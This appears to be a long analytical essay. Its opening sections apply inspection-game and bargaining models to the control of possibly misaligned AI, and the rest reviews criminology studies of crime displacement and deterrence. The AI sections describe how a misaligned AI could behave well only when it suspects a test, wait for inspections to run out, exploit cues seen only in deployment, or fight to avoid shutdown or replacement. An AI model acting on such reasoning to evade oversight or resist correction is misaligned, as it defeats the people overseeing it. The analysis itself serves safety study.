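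A promise to keep inspecting the AI's work is hard to keep. When the AI is always honest, inspectors find nothing, and managers will be tempted to cut the inspection budget. If the AI expects them to give in, the promise won't deter it. An automatic system that selects work for inspection at random would be more credible than a manager's stated intention, as long as nobody could quietly turn it off.

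Commitment is also weaker when inspections can run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other player can see when each one happens. Suppose there is one inspection for three days, and the other player gains as much from a successful violation as it loses from being caught. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector comes on the first day with a probability of one in four. If the inspection is still unused, the probability is one in three on the second day, and the inspector always comes on the third. Committing to this schedule deters violations while the inspection is unused, but there is a 50% chance of using it before the last day, after which nothing deters a violation. An AI that could tell when a company had used up its reviews would have the same reason to wait.

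A fixed schedule also has the drawback of limiting how a company can respond to violations. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, compares committing to enforcement in advance with adjusting it to the violations that occur, in cases where enforcement can still repair the harm. A company that can undo a bad change to its software may do well to respond flexibly, but a flexible response can't repair irreversible harm.

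### When an AI cannot recognise a test

Testing works less well when the AI can recognise a test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) mentions the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. A misaligned AI could likewise behave well during tests and pursue its own goals afterwards.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an AI that can't tell tests from the real task. A developer gives the AI a number of tests and then decides whether to deploy it. The tests look like the real task, and the AI doesn't remember earlier ones, so it doesn't know where it is in the sequence. A developer can prevent it from remembering by restarting it from the same state. In the model, the developer can neither punish the AI nor limit what it does once deployed.

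The AI can take a good action or a bad one each time. In deployment, a bad action gives a misaligned AI a benefit of R, and a good action costs it 1. Actions in tests have no direct effect on it, and it gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. If the developer insists on good actions in all N tests, always behaving badly means the AI never gets deployed, while always behaving well means it gets deployed only to do what it dislikes. Its best strategy is to choose at random, taking the good action with probability

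N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

More tests make the AI behave better and also make it more likely to reveal itself. Suppose R is 9. With one test, the AI behaves well 45% of the time, so it has a 45% chance of passing. With ten tests, it behaves well on each one 82% of the time but has only a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, those figures are 88% and about 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues call these the disciplining and screening effects. Screening is best when a bad action would do much more harm than a good one does good. If the stakes are more even, the developer may prefer to deploy a misaligned AI that usually behaves well. With R at 9 and many tests, a developer that accepts just under 90% good behaviour can get almost the same rate in deployment. Unlike screening, this works only if the developer commits to the rule. Otherwise it would be tempted to deploy the well-disciplined AI whatever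 the test results, and the AI would then have no reason to behave well.

An AI with a memory could also be uncertain if the developer chose the number of tests at random. This works only if the developer makes a strong commitment, because at some point a misaligned AI will certainly take the bad action, and the developer must be willing to deploy it at that point. Without that commitment, the tests don't help the developer.

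Suppose an AI sees a plan that would succeed 40% of the time in deployment, but it knows that there are ten tests for every real opportunity. If it can't tell them apart, its perceived chance of success is 40% divided by 11, or about 3.6%. If the threshold formula gives 5% as the minimum chance at which the AI would attempt harm, this uncertainty is enough to deter it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that its situation is a test, would weaken this effect. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works when the AI has partial hints, as long as every clue that appears in deployment also appears in some tests. Suppose a clue that usually means deployment also appears in 1% of tests, and the AI misbehaves 10% of the time when it sees the clue. Over 5,000 tests, it would have less than a 1% chance of never misbehaving. Rarer clues would require more tests, and a clue that never appeared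 in tests would let the AI wait until deployment to misbehave.

The developer must also be able to recognise a bad action. This is feasible for a mathematical proof but much harder for long-term projects. It would also be hard for the subtle flaws that CoCo-Q puts into safety research. Chen and colleagues add that a misaligned AI may behave worse if it expects a like-minded AI to follow it after a failed test. They also warn that running an AI repeatedly with altered memories may be wrong if the AI's welfare matters.

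*Friend or Foe* (2025) examines how a designer can limit the damage from a possibly misaligned AI by choosing what information to give it and how much discretion to leave it, rather than by trying to detect misalignment. This approach would be useful where realistic tests are impossible, but it does not depend on deterring the AI.

### Misjudged strength and broken bargains

If AIs become powerful enough to have a real chance of winning a fight against people, each side will estimate the other's strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a model that political scientists use to explain wars. Goldstein considers AIs that together have roughly human-level power, think strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

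When two sides fight over a pot of resources, each has a chance to win it, but the fighting destroys part of the pot. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, each expects to get 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the original pot by fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both.

The agreement becomes impossible if the sides misjudge their strength. Suppose each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects war to be worth 56% of what is at stake, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein calls this an information failure and thinks it especially likely between AIs and people. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. Both sides also have reasons to bluff, and people may be overconfident because they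 don't think of AIs as agents that could fight.

If an AI underrates the safeguards around it, showing it that an attempt would fail might correct the error but could also reveal how the safeguards work. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AIs may be better than people at proving facts about themselves, for example by letting others inspect copies of them. But early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they gain this ability.

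Even with accurate estimates, a bargain can fail because one side can't commit to keeping it. Suppose AIs have a 20% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance in ten years, and war would always destroy 20% of what is at stake. If people fight now, they can expect 64% of the original total. If they wait, the AIs will eventually be able to demand at least the 48% they could expect from war, leaving people with at most 52%. People might therefore prefer to fight while they are stronger, as some states have done when their prospects worsened. The AIs could anticipate this and attack first.

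An agreement about an off-switch has the same problem, because accepting the switch would itself make the AIs weaker. In Saklakov's model, people who expect an AI to gain from fighting also have a reason to shut it down first. An AI that expects this would have less to gain from cooperating.

The direction of the power shift depends on which AI is deciding. AIs as a group may gain power for years, which favours waiting, but a particular model facing replacement may see both people and its successor as rivals.

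Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that they gain more from peace. Better measurement would reduce misjudgements, while slower growth would make today's bargains easier to keep. The model is less useful when a single weak instance is considering sabotage, because it has little bargaining power and can choose an act that nobody notices.

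### Selecting for patience

Companies will try to get rid of AIs that they catch attempting harm. The misaligned AIs that remain could then be mainly those that attempt harm only when success is likely. Suppose a company trains 100 models. Eighty are aligned, ten will attempt harm if they see at least a 2% chance of success, and ten will do so only if they see at least a 30% chance. The company tests them all with opportunities that seem to offer a 10% chance of success. The ten models with the 2% threshold make an attempt, while the ten with the 30% threshold behave exactly like the aligned models.

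If the company discards the models it catches, the misaligned share falls from 20% to about 11%. The company is safer, but all the remaining misaligned models are patient, and it has seen no sign of them. If it instead retrains the ten impatient models, and half become aligned while the other half only learn to avoid attempts that are likely to fail, there will be 15 patient misaligned models instead of ten. The misaligned share still falls, to 15%, but fewer of the remaining attempts will be likely to fail.

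This argument assumes that misaligned models differ in patience, that patient models would turn down most of the opportunities the tests offer, and that they can recognise a good opportunity. The increase from 10 to 15 happens only if retraining changes when a model attempts harm without changing its goals. If retraining reliably removed the goals, or if tests could convincingly offer odds above 30%, the company would also reduce the number of patient models.

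Replacing models quickly also makes waiting riskier for a misaligned model. If it waits for a 30% chance of success, the company may retire it first, but if it acts at 2%, it will probably fail in view of its developers. The danger comes mainly from a patient model that stays in use for a long time or expects its successors to share its goals.

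## Field studies of whether blocking crime reduces it or moves it

The attempt threshold compares one harmful act with no attempt at all, but a thief who finds a car locked can also take another one. Since the 1970s, criminologists have tried to measure how often this displacement happens, mostly by counting crimes before and after security changes, and sometimes by running experiments.

Many of the measures examined in field studies belong to situational crime prevention. One of its founding works, a 1976 British Home Office study called *Crime as Opportunity*, looked at vandalism on buses in Manchester. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* reports that the back seats upstairs on buses with only a driver had more than twenty times as much damage as the front seats on buses that also had a conductor. The Home Office researchers attributed the gap to supervision because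 it was too large to be explained by differences between the passengers.

### Five families of techniques

Cornish and Clarke later sorted the available methods into 25 techniques in five families. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022) uses the same five headings in its guidance for British police:

- More effort: a steering lock has to be broken or bypassed before a thief can drive the car away.
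- More risk: better street lighting makes it likelier that somebody will see a robbery.
- Less reward: an ink tag stains a stolen coat, so the thief can't easily wear or sell it.
- Less provocation: an orderly taxi queue late at night prevents fights over whose turn it is.
- Fewer excuses: a roadside sign that displays each car's speed makes it hard for drivers to tell themselves they hadn't noticed.

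Few of these measures make a crime impossible. A shop that hangs its coats with the hooks facing alternate ways makes it hard to grab an armful and run, though someone can still steal one. A thief who takes a single coat gets less for the same risk, and some people will decide that stealing isn't worth it.

An offender also has several chances during a crime to decide whether to continue. Cornish described theft for joyriding as a script of nine steps, from collecting tools and entering a car park to breaking into a car and driving it out. The attempt can fail at any step. Security staff may notice the thief loitering, the owner may come back, or the car park may have closed its gates for the night. Some of these obstacles physically stop the thief, while others only make the next step look too risky or too much trouble.

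Crime moving elsewhere is less of a worry with measures that reduce provocation, because that worry applies mainly to people who arrive intending to commit a crime. According to the POP Center, these measures grew out of Richard Wortley's observation that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment led to violence in both prisons and pubs. A man who gets into a fight because a bar is too crowded may not have wanted a fight when he arrived. If the bar adds seats, he has no reason to look for a fight somewhere else.

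### The objection that crime will only move

The classic objection to situational measures is that they leave the offender's motives unchanged. A burglar who needs money will still need it after the locks on an estate improve, and could turn to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto also counted as displacement cases in which one offender replaces another, as when the burglar gives up and somebody with better tools burgles the same houses. This kind of displacement is easy to overlook because it can happen without the blocked offender changing plans.

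The objection assumes that the motive lasts and that the next opportunity is nearly as good. It also assumes a fixed group of people set on offending. Criminologists who doubt this sometimes cite a 1928 study in which Hartshorne and May gave schoolchildren the chance to cheat in tests, lie about it and steal from the puzzles they were using, and many did. If ordinary people offend because an easy chance comes along, removing it may leave nobody looking for another.

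A measure also reduces crime overall unless nearly all the crime it blocks moves elsewhere. Suppose new locks prevent 100 burglaries on an estate, 30 burglaries move to the next estate, and burglars who are unsure which streets have the locks commit 10 fewer elsewhere. The net effect is 100 − 30 + 10, or 80 fewer burglaries. Partial displacement can still matter if the crime becomes more serious when it moves, or if it shifts from people who can afford protection to people who can't.

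### Counting the cases

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) is the widest survey of situational measures. Of the more than 200 evaluations it covered, 102 either looked for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, or had the data to do so. These contained 574 observations, since one evaluation might examine both neighbouring streets and other types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the size of the effects, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented.

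These percentages show how often displacement or diffusion appeared, but not how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the totals as a general guide. A result can be consistent with displacement because crime rose nearby for an unrelated reason. Even so, if blocked crime nearly always moved to the obvious next place, displacement should have appeared in far more than a quarter of the observations.

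Related evidence comes from hot-spot policing, in which police concentrate on the few street corners, blocks or addresses where crime is most common. Some of these programmes also change the setting, for example by improving lighting, but about two-thirds mainly add patrols or enforcement. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials. The studies contained 78 tests, and in 62 of these the original researchers reported a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder.

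Hot-spot policing had a small average effect on crime, at 0.132 standard deviations, or about an eighth of the usual variation between places. The effect was 0.109 in randomised trials and 0.171 in studies with weaker designs. There is reason to trust the lower figure more, because police usually choose a hot spot after a bad period, and crime often then falls whatever anyone does. Random assignment guards against this because the untreated hot spots have also had a bad period. Braga and Weisburd (2020) write that there is now little disagreement that hot-spot policing has a significant effect, but that the effect's size raises questions about what to recommend.

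Braga, Turchan and colleagues could also measure crime in the surrounding area in 40 tests. The results leaned towards a fall in nearby crime (diffusion) in 29 tests and towards a rise (displacement) in 11, with a small fall on average. Only one test, an experiment in Philadelphia, found a statistically significant shift of crime to nearby areas. Officers there patrolled 60 violent hot spots on foot for 12 weeks. Street violence in the hot spots fell by 23%, and this fall was larger than the amount of violence that moved nearby.

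A single programme can reduce some crimes and move others. When police in Newark, New Jersey, increased their presence in one area, violence fell by 30% there and also fell in the surrounding block. Robbery, however, seemed to move to the surrounding block and to the hours when the operation wasn't running. In nearby Camden, the benefits of extra patrols appeared to spread for violence, burglary and drug offences, while vehicle crime moved. An average across all crimes can hide these differences. The crimes that seemed to move, robbery and vehicle crime, are ones people commit for money.

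### Crime that nobody counted

All of these figures depend on researchers checking the places and types of crime to which offenders might move. Of the 78 hot-spot tests, 32 didn't measure displacement, and most of the rest measured it only in the next block or two. If a burglar drove across town or turned to fraud, researchers would mistakenly count that as crime prevented. Braga, Turchan and colleagues quote an older warning by Barr and Pease that even if displacement were complete, part of it would fall outside the areas and crimes under study or be too scattered to notice. Barr and Pease concluded that "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue".

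Studies of other kinds of policing also often don't measure whether crime moved elsewhere. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a systematic review, found that crime fell by 13% in areas where police stopped more pedestrians, based on nine studies. Only four studies measured whether crime had moved.

Displacement can also distort a study's main result. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder*, an evaluation of street safety workers in San Francisco, compared intersections where the workers were on duty with intersections where they weren't. If offenders moved from the staffed intersections to the unstaffed ones, crime would fall at the former and rise at the latter, making the programme appear more effective than it was. The evaluators therefore repeated the analysis without the neighbouring intersections, though this doesn't account for crime that moved further away.

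*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered medium-sized or large areas instead of single hot spots, and found that displacement was uncommon there too. This finding makes it less likely that the hot-spot studies missed large amounts of crime moving a few streets beyond the areas they watched, although it can't rule out a switch to a quite different offence.

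### Looking for displacement in Jersey City

Most evaluations treat displacement as a side issue and use whatever police records are available. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) summarise a project they designed specifically to detect displacement in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police worked intensively for about six months in one area with a street drug market and another with street prostitution, but not in the surrounding streets. Trained observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the two areas and their surroundings, so the researchers didn't have to rely on residents' reports.

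Visible drug dealing and prostitution fell in both the target areas and the surrounding streets. The effect on the surrounding streets was 0.395 standard deviations for prostitution and 0.124 for drugs.

Interviews with offenders suggested why so few had moved. People selling sex relied on regular customers who knew where to find them, and they were uneasy about unfamiliar places. Drug sellers said setting up on somebody else's territory could get them killed. Some offenders changed their methods, for instance by arranging to meet customers in advance, which street observers would have had trouble seeing.

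The Jersey City study is the most careful of its kind, but it covers only two sites, both street markets. Unlike burglars, sellers who move have to bring their customers with them. The researchers had also planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police did too little there for a proper test. The study therefore provides good evidence that street markets can be hard to move, but little evidence about theft.

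### The experiment in Bogotá

In a much larger experiment in 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá to assign 1,919 streets at random to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021) reports no meaningful or statistically significant fall in crime overall. The researchers' best estimate was that crime fell modestly on the treated streets and moved nearby, and they could rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

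An earlier version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), shows how small changes can add up to this result. Untreated streets had about 92 minutes of patrols a day, and the police added 77 minutes on the treated ones. Over eight months, the extra patrols were associated with about 0.1 fewer reported crimes per street, from a starting point of 0.74. Together, patrols and services prevented roughly 100 crimes on the treated streets. But the roughly 52,000 streets within 250 metres of a street with extra patrols had on average 0.017 more crimes each. That is about one extra crime for every 60 streets, too few for residents to notice, but it adds up to about 870 across the city.

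The researchers estimated that the two policies together left Bogotá with 813 more crimes than it would have had otherwise, an increase of 2%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the data were compatible with anything from about 900 fewer crimes to about 1,900 more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that patrols increased crime, but it is much better evidence that they didn't reduce it by a lot.

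Property crime and violent crime appeared to respond differently. The estimates were 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones, with 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own, and the evidence that the two kinds of crime differed was only moderately strong. The researchers' explanation is that a thief who avoids one street still wants money and can steal on another. An assault often comes from a quarrel, and if a police officer is present when tempers rise, the quarrel may be over before the people involved meet again. The patrols didn't lead to more arrests, so any fall in crime on the treated streets came from people choosing not to offend there, and those people were free to go elsewhere.

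The Bogotá results may differ so much from those of the earlier hot-spot studies because the earlier studies were too small. Blattman and colleagues point out that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group and that many measured crime only a block or two away. They would not have detected one extra crime per 60 streets. But an average fall in nearby crime as large as the American studies had found was still just within the range consistent with the Bogotá data, so the two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other.

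The Bogotá experiment also has weaknesses. Braga, Turchan and colleagues, who included an early version in their review, noted that many of the streets were next to one another, so treating one could easily have affected the next. They also thought the study mixed up violent and property crimes, since it counted some robberies as property crime and left out some thefts. Blattman and colleagues had expected effects on neighboring streets, so they grouped the untreated streets by distance from treated ones and used thousands of simulated assignments to work out how large a difference could arise by chance. Many of their streets also had too little crime to count as hot spots in the American sense, but the pattern was the same when they looked only at the few hundred with the most crime.

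Research on other crimes with lasting motives fits the Bogotá explanation. Blattman and colleagues cite the economist Melissa Dell's finding that drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when the Mexican authorities stepped up enforcement against it. Traffickers have a large, steady income to protect and can pay for a longer route.

### Car theft

Cars make a good test because governments and manufacturers have protected them in several different ways. Manufacturers fitted steering locks to all new cars in England from January 1971, while older cars stayed as they were. *Crime as Opportunity* compared cars taken in London before and after:

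| | 1969 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars taken | 192 | 47 |
| Older cars taken | 725 | 871 |
| All cars taken | 917 | 918 |

Thefts of new cars fell by 145 and thefts of older cars rose by 146, so the locks may have displaced almost all the thefts they blocked. But the comparison uses only two years and has no city without the locks to compare with London. If car theft was rising for other reasons in the early 1970s, thefts of older cars would have increased even without the locks, and the locks may have prevented some thefts.

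West Germany made steering locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s. Car theft there fell sharply and stayed lower. Thieves who couldn't defeat the lock had no unprotected older cars to steal instead. The two countries differed in other ways too, but the contrast is what one would expect if London's thieves were switching to whichever cars were easiest to steal.

Protecting only new cars can still reduce theft overall. From 1998, the European Union required new cars to have electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key. The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard studied thefts in the Netherlands and found that they fell greatly overall, even after allowing for extra thefts of older cars. An immobiliser is harder to beat than a steering lock. An older car is also a poor substitute for a thief who plans to sell a nearly new one,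 though it would suit someone who only wants to get home.

Tracking devices test more directly whether it matters what thieves can see. Lojack is a small radio transmitter inside a car that helps police find the car if it is stolen. In Mexico, Ford put it into a number of new car models in some states but not in others, and the public knew which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, but 18% of that reduction reappeared as thefts of the same models in states where they had no tracker. For every 100 of these cars that thieves would otherwise have stolen, they stole 52. About nine of the other 48 thefts moved to other states, and about 39 were prevented.

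In the United States the same device was hidden, with no sign of it on the outside of the car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, explain why this should change the result. A visible precaution such as a deadbolt may send a burglar to the house next door. When the precaution is hidden, thieves can't tell which cars to avoid, so every car becomes riskier to steal. Suppose one car in 50 has a tracker. A thief who steals one car has a 2% chance of picking one with a tracker, but a thief who steals 50 has about a 64% chance of picking at least one. Hidden trackers should therefore worry people who steal cars for a living the most.

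Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities, and less in the rest of the state, when the Lojack tracker arrived. Other kinds of crime hardly changed, so there was no sign that car thieves had switched to burglary. The owners who paid for the device got less than a tenth of the total benefit, because it did not deter thieves from their cars in particular. Individual owners therefore have little reason to buy one, even though each extra tracker brought the city benefits worth many times its cost.

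Gonzalez-Navarro draws this contrast in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier version of the Mexican study, writing that trackers hurt other owners when thieves can tell which cars have them. The evidence comes from two countries with different police forces and markets for stolen cars, so some of the difference in results may have other causes. But the same device moved some thefts elsewhere when thieves could tell which cars had it, and it seems to have protected cars without it when they couldn't.

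### Suicide and the gas supply

In 1988, Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew used data on suicide, rather than crime, to test whether people with very strong motives switch to another method when one is blocked. In the 1950s, British homes used poisonous gas made from coal for cooking and heating, and it was involved in a large share of suicides. Over the next two decades, suppliers replaced it with non-toxic natural gas, and deaths from domestic gas almost disappeared. If everyone had turned to another method, the total number of suicides would have stayed the same, but in England and Wales it fell from about 5,700 in 1963 to about 3,700 in 1975. In Birmingham, suicides by gas dropped from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in the city's overall suicide rate.

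Some people probably did turn to other methods, and other changes in British life may have contributed to the national fall. Still, a decline this large is hard to explain if people in despair always find a substitute. Clarke and Mayhew argued that people blocked from committing a crime would not always find a substitute either, since their motives are usually weaker. That inference is open to question because how long a motive lasts also matters. A suicidal crisis can be overwhelming and still pass within hours or days, and somebody who gets through it may never try again. A professional car thief's wish for money is much milder, but it persists. The gas study is evidence that an intense motive may pass while an opportunity is blocked, but it is weaker evidence about motives that last.

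### What makes blocked crime move

The car studies suggest that whether crime falls or moves depends heavily on how many targets are protected. In Germany every car had locks, so thieves had no easy alternative. In London only new cars had them, and thieves could still turn to hundreds of thousands of older ones. In Bogotá, the police doubled their patrols on about two streets in a patrol area of 130, so an offender could usually avoid the extra officers by walking round the corner.

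Thin coverage can still work if offenders can't tell where it is. Police in Rajasthan, India, tested fixed checkpoints for drunk drivers against ones that moved from road to road. The moving checkpoints cut accidents at night by 17% and deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no clear effect. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, an overview from a network of researchers who study governance, reports the explanation that drivers learned where the checkpoints were and responded strategically. Drivers who know which road the police are on can take another, but if the police could be on any road, drivers can avoid the risk of being caught only by staying sober or not driving.

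The same uncertainty probably accounts for much of the diffusion researchers have found. At Surrey University, cameras covered three car parks, and crime fell in those three and in a fourth nearby that had no coverage. In some projects crime fell before the new measures started, perhaps because offenders had heard about them and assumed they were already working. Part of this early fall may be the usual recovery from a bad period, but Bowers and Johnson found an early fall across 21 burglary projects in Britain. Benefits that depend on a mistaken belief may not last once offenders learn the measures' real limits.

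Even an offender who knows where the protection ends may find it hard to switch. Passengers on the London Underground used to cheat ticket machines by wrapping 10p coins in foil so that they passed for 50p coins. After the authorities dealt with this, fake £1 coins appeared, and local officials assumed that the same people were responsible, but Clarke doubted it. Anybody can wrap a coin in foil, but making a working fake of a £1 coin takes metalworking equipment. The two kinds of fake also turned up at different stations, so they were probably the work of different people. A new crime that appears after an old one has been blocked isn't always displacement, and the need for skill or equipment can stop most casual offenders from taking the obvious next step.

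Switching also gets easier as offenders learn. The criminologist Paul Ekblom has compared crime prevention to an arms race, in which each new obstacle gives offenders a reason to find a way past it. Car thieves learned to defeat steering locks fairly easily, and immobilisers then delayed them for longer. Field experiments are poorly suited to measuring this effect. The police operation in Philadelphia lasted 12 weeks, the one in Jersey City six months and the one in Bogotá eight months. That is long enough for an offender to move to another street, but perhaps not to learn a new type of crime.

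## What people who might offend believe about getting caught

How well a patrol or a prison sentence deters people depends on how likely they think they are to face it. Thieves in Bogotá could see the extra police officers, but people can't directly observe a county's conviction rate. Criminologists call the study of these beliefs and their effect on behaviour perceptual deterrence.

### What residents know about punishment

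For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck, Sever and colleagues telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with actual punishment levels. If tough policies deter by making people more afraid of punishment, residents of counties that punish more should believe that punishment there is more certain, severe or swift. Of 20 estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment, two were significant in the expected direction, one was significant in the opposite direction and 17 did not differ significantly from zero. Chance alone would usually produce about one significant result in 20.

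Punishment may still deter, since people in strict and lenient counties alike may believe that robbery leads to prison often enough to make it a bad idea. But a county that raises its conviction rate will get little extra deterrence if nobody notices the change.

Most residents will never rob anyone and have no reason to know the risks, but the study found no significant differences between criminals and non-criminals, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. People may also be bad at giving percentages but still know that, say, police solve more homicides than burglaries. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) therefore compared how people ranked levels of punishment with the true rankings, again using answers from 1,500 people in 54 counties. The rankings didn't match either.

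Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* is somewhat more favourable. People know the punishments the law allows, though imperfectly, and they respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour relevant to them. Someone who often drives home after drinking has a reason to notice new police checkpoints. Few people have a similar reason to follow homicide convictions, which may be why Kleck and colleagues, who asked about serious crimes, found so little.

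### How offenders learn the risk

Offenders can learn from their own experience. The Pathways to Desistance study followed 1,354 young people in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court had found them guilty of a serious offence. Interviewers repeatedly asked them what crimes they had committed and how likely they thought they were to get caught.

*Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) uses a model in which people combine their existing beliefs with new evidence. As an invented example, suppose a teenager's beliefs are equivalent to having seen three arrests in ten crimes, a 30% risk. An arrest for the next crime would raise the estimate to four in eleven, or 36%, while getting away with it would lower the estimate to three in eleven, or 27%. If the teenager's estimate were instead based on 30 arrests in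 100 crimes, another arrest would raise it only to 31 in 101, or about 31%.

Anwar and Loughran found that people who committed one crime and were arrested raised their estimate of the chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with people who committed one and avoided arrest. More experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as the model predicts.

Weak enforcement can therefore lead people to think a crime is safe to commit. If police make an arrest for only one of the teenager's next ten crimes, the total becomes four arrests for 20 crimes, and the teenager's estimate of the risk falls from 30% to 20% despite the new arrest. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) report in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* that undetected crimes did lower perceived risk in the Pathways group. The most frequent offenders also saw a lower risk of getting caught than the others did, and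 this gap remained after three years.

The gap could arise because seeing little risk leads people to commit more crime, or because committing more crime teaches them that the risk is low. The economist Lance Lochner found that young people who thought arrest less likely were more likely to commit crimes later, so the belief came before at least some of the crimes. That doesn't prove the belief caused the crimes, because a skilled thief may have good reason to expect to get away with it.

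The effect of an arrest on offenders' beliefs about risk also fades. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) used the Pathways interviews and a similar survey in Denver. People arrested recently had raised their estimates of the risk considerably, while those arrested earlier in the same interview period showed only a small, non-significant change. They seemed to drift back towards their earlier beliefs, which a perfect Bayesian learner would not do. An authority that relies on one frightening experience may therefore need to repeat it.

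Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime, such as assault, also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes committed for money, though possibly by a little less than for aggressive crimes. A crackdown on one offence could therefore discourage others. But Loughran and colleagues warn that it could also push offenders towards crimes that police are not targeting, especially if the crackdown takes officers away from those crimes.

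### Small risks and uncertain ones

Loughran and colleagues report that when people thought their chance of being caught was below about 30%, a rise in that perceived chance made no detectable difference to offending. Between about 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as the perceived chance rose, and above 90% it fell faster.

An attempt threshold would produce a similar pattern, because only changes in risk that cross it affect the decision. The data can't show that 30% is a threshold for everyone, since the sample was serious young offenders, and those who report very low risks may differ from the rest in other ways. But the result suggests that improving enforcement from very weak to weak may not deter committed offenders at all.

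Uncertainty about the risk of getting caught seems to strengthen deterrence when people think that risk is low. Among young people who thought they were unlikely to be caught for crimes committed for money, perceived risk had a stronger deterrent effect on those who were less sure of their estimate. Loughran and colleagues connect this to experiments in which people prefer a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one whose odds could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. They suggest that police could vary patrols unpredictably, which might deter more crime without extra officers. This fits the drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, which worked better when they moved from road to road.

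### Certainty and severity

Many scholars since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century have held that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. *Deterrence*, a chapter by the criminologist Daniel Nagin that restates the conclusions of a 2013 review, narrows this claim to the certainty of being caught. Punishment also depends on prosecution, conviction and sentencing. Almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns capture, so that evidence doesn't show that making prison more certain after an arrest would have the same effect.

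Some of the best evidence comes from sudden changes in policing made for reasons unrelated to crime. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In 2002 and 2003, the police presence around the Mall in Washington, D.C., reportedly grew by half whenever the government raised the terrorism alert level, and crime there fell significantly.

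The evidence that longer sentences deter crime is weaker. Offenders in Florida face much heavier penalties once they turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Hjalmarsson found that young men across the United States raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts would try them, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime. So ignorance of the penalties can't fully explain why harsher ones often fail to deter.

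Nagin also describes exceptions. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the longer sentence. The threat deterred some crime, but the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit of preventing those crimes.

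A short sentence can deter people well if they are almost certain to receive it. In a randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail, even for a short time. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Capture still has to lead to something unpleasant, but lengthening an already long sentence seems to deter few more people.

Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reach a similar conclusion from two decades of economics research. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. Becker's model predicts the effect of jobs.

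Capture matters so much partly because an arrest, even without a prison sentence, can make someone lose their job or their family's respect. In a study of domestic violence in Milwaukee, arrest reduced later violence among offenders who were married and employed, but increased it among those who were unmarried and unemployed. The POP Center reports that offenders say in interviews that they worry more about being caught than about what would follow. It suggests this is because they can reduce the risk of capture by being careful, but can do little about the punishment once caught.

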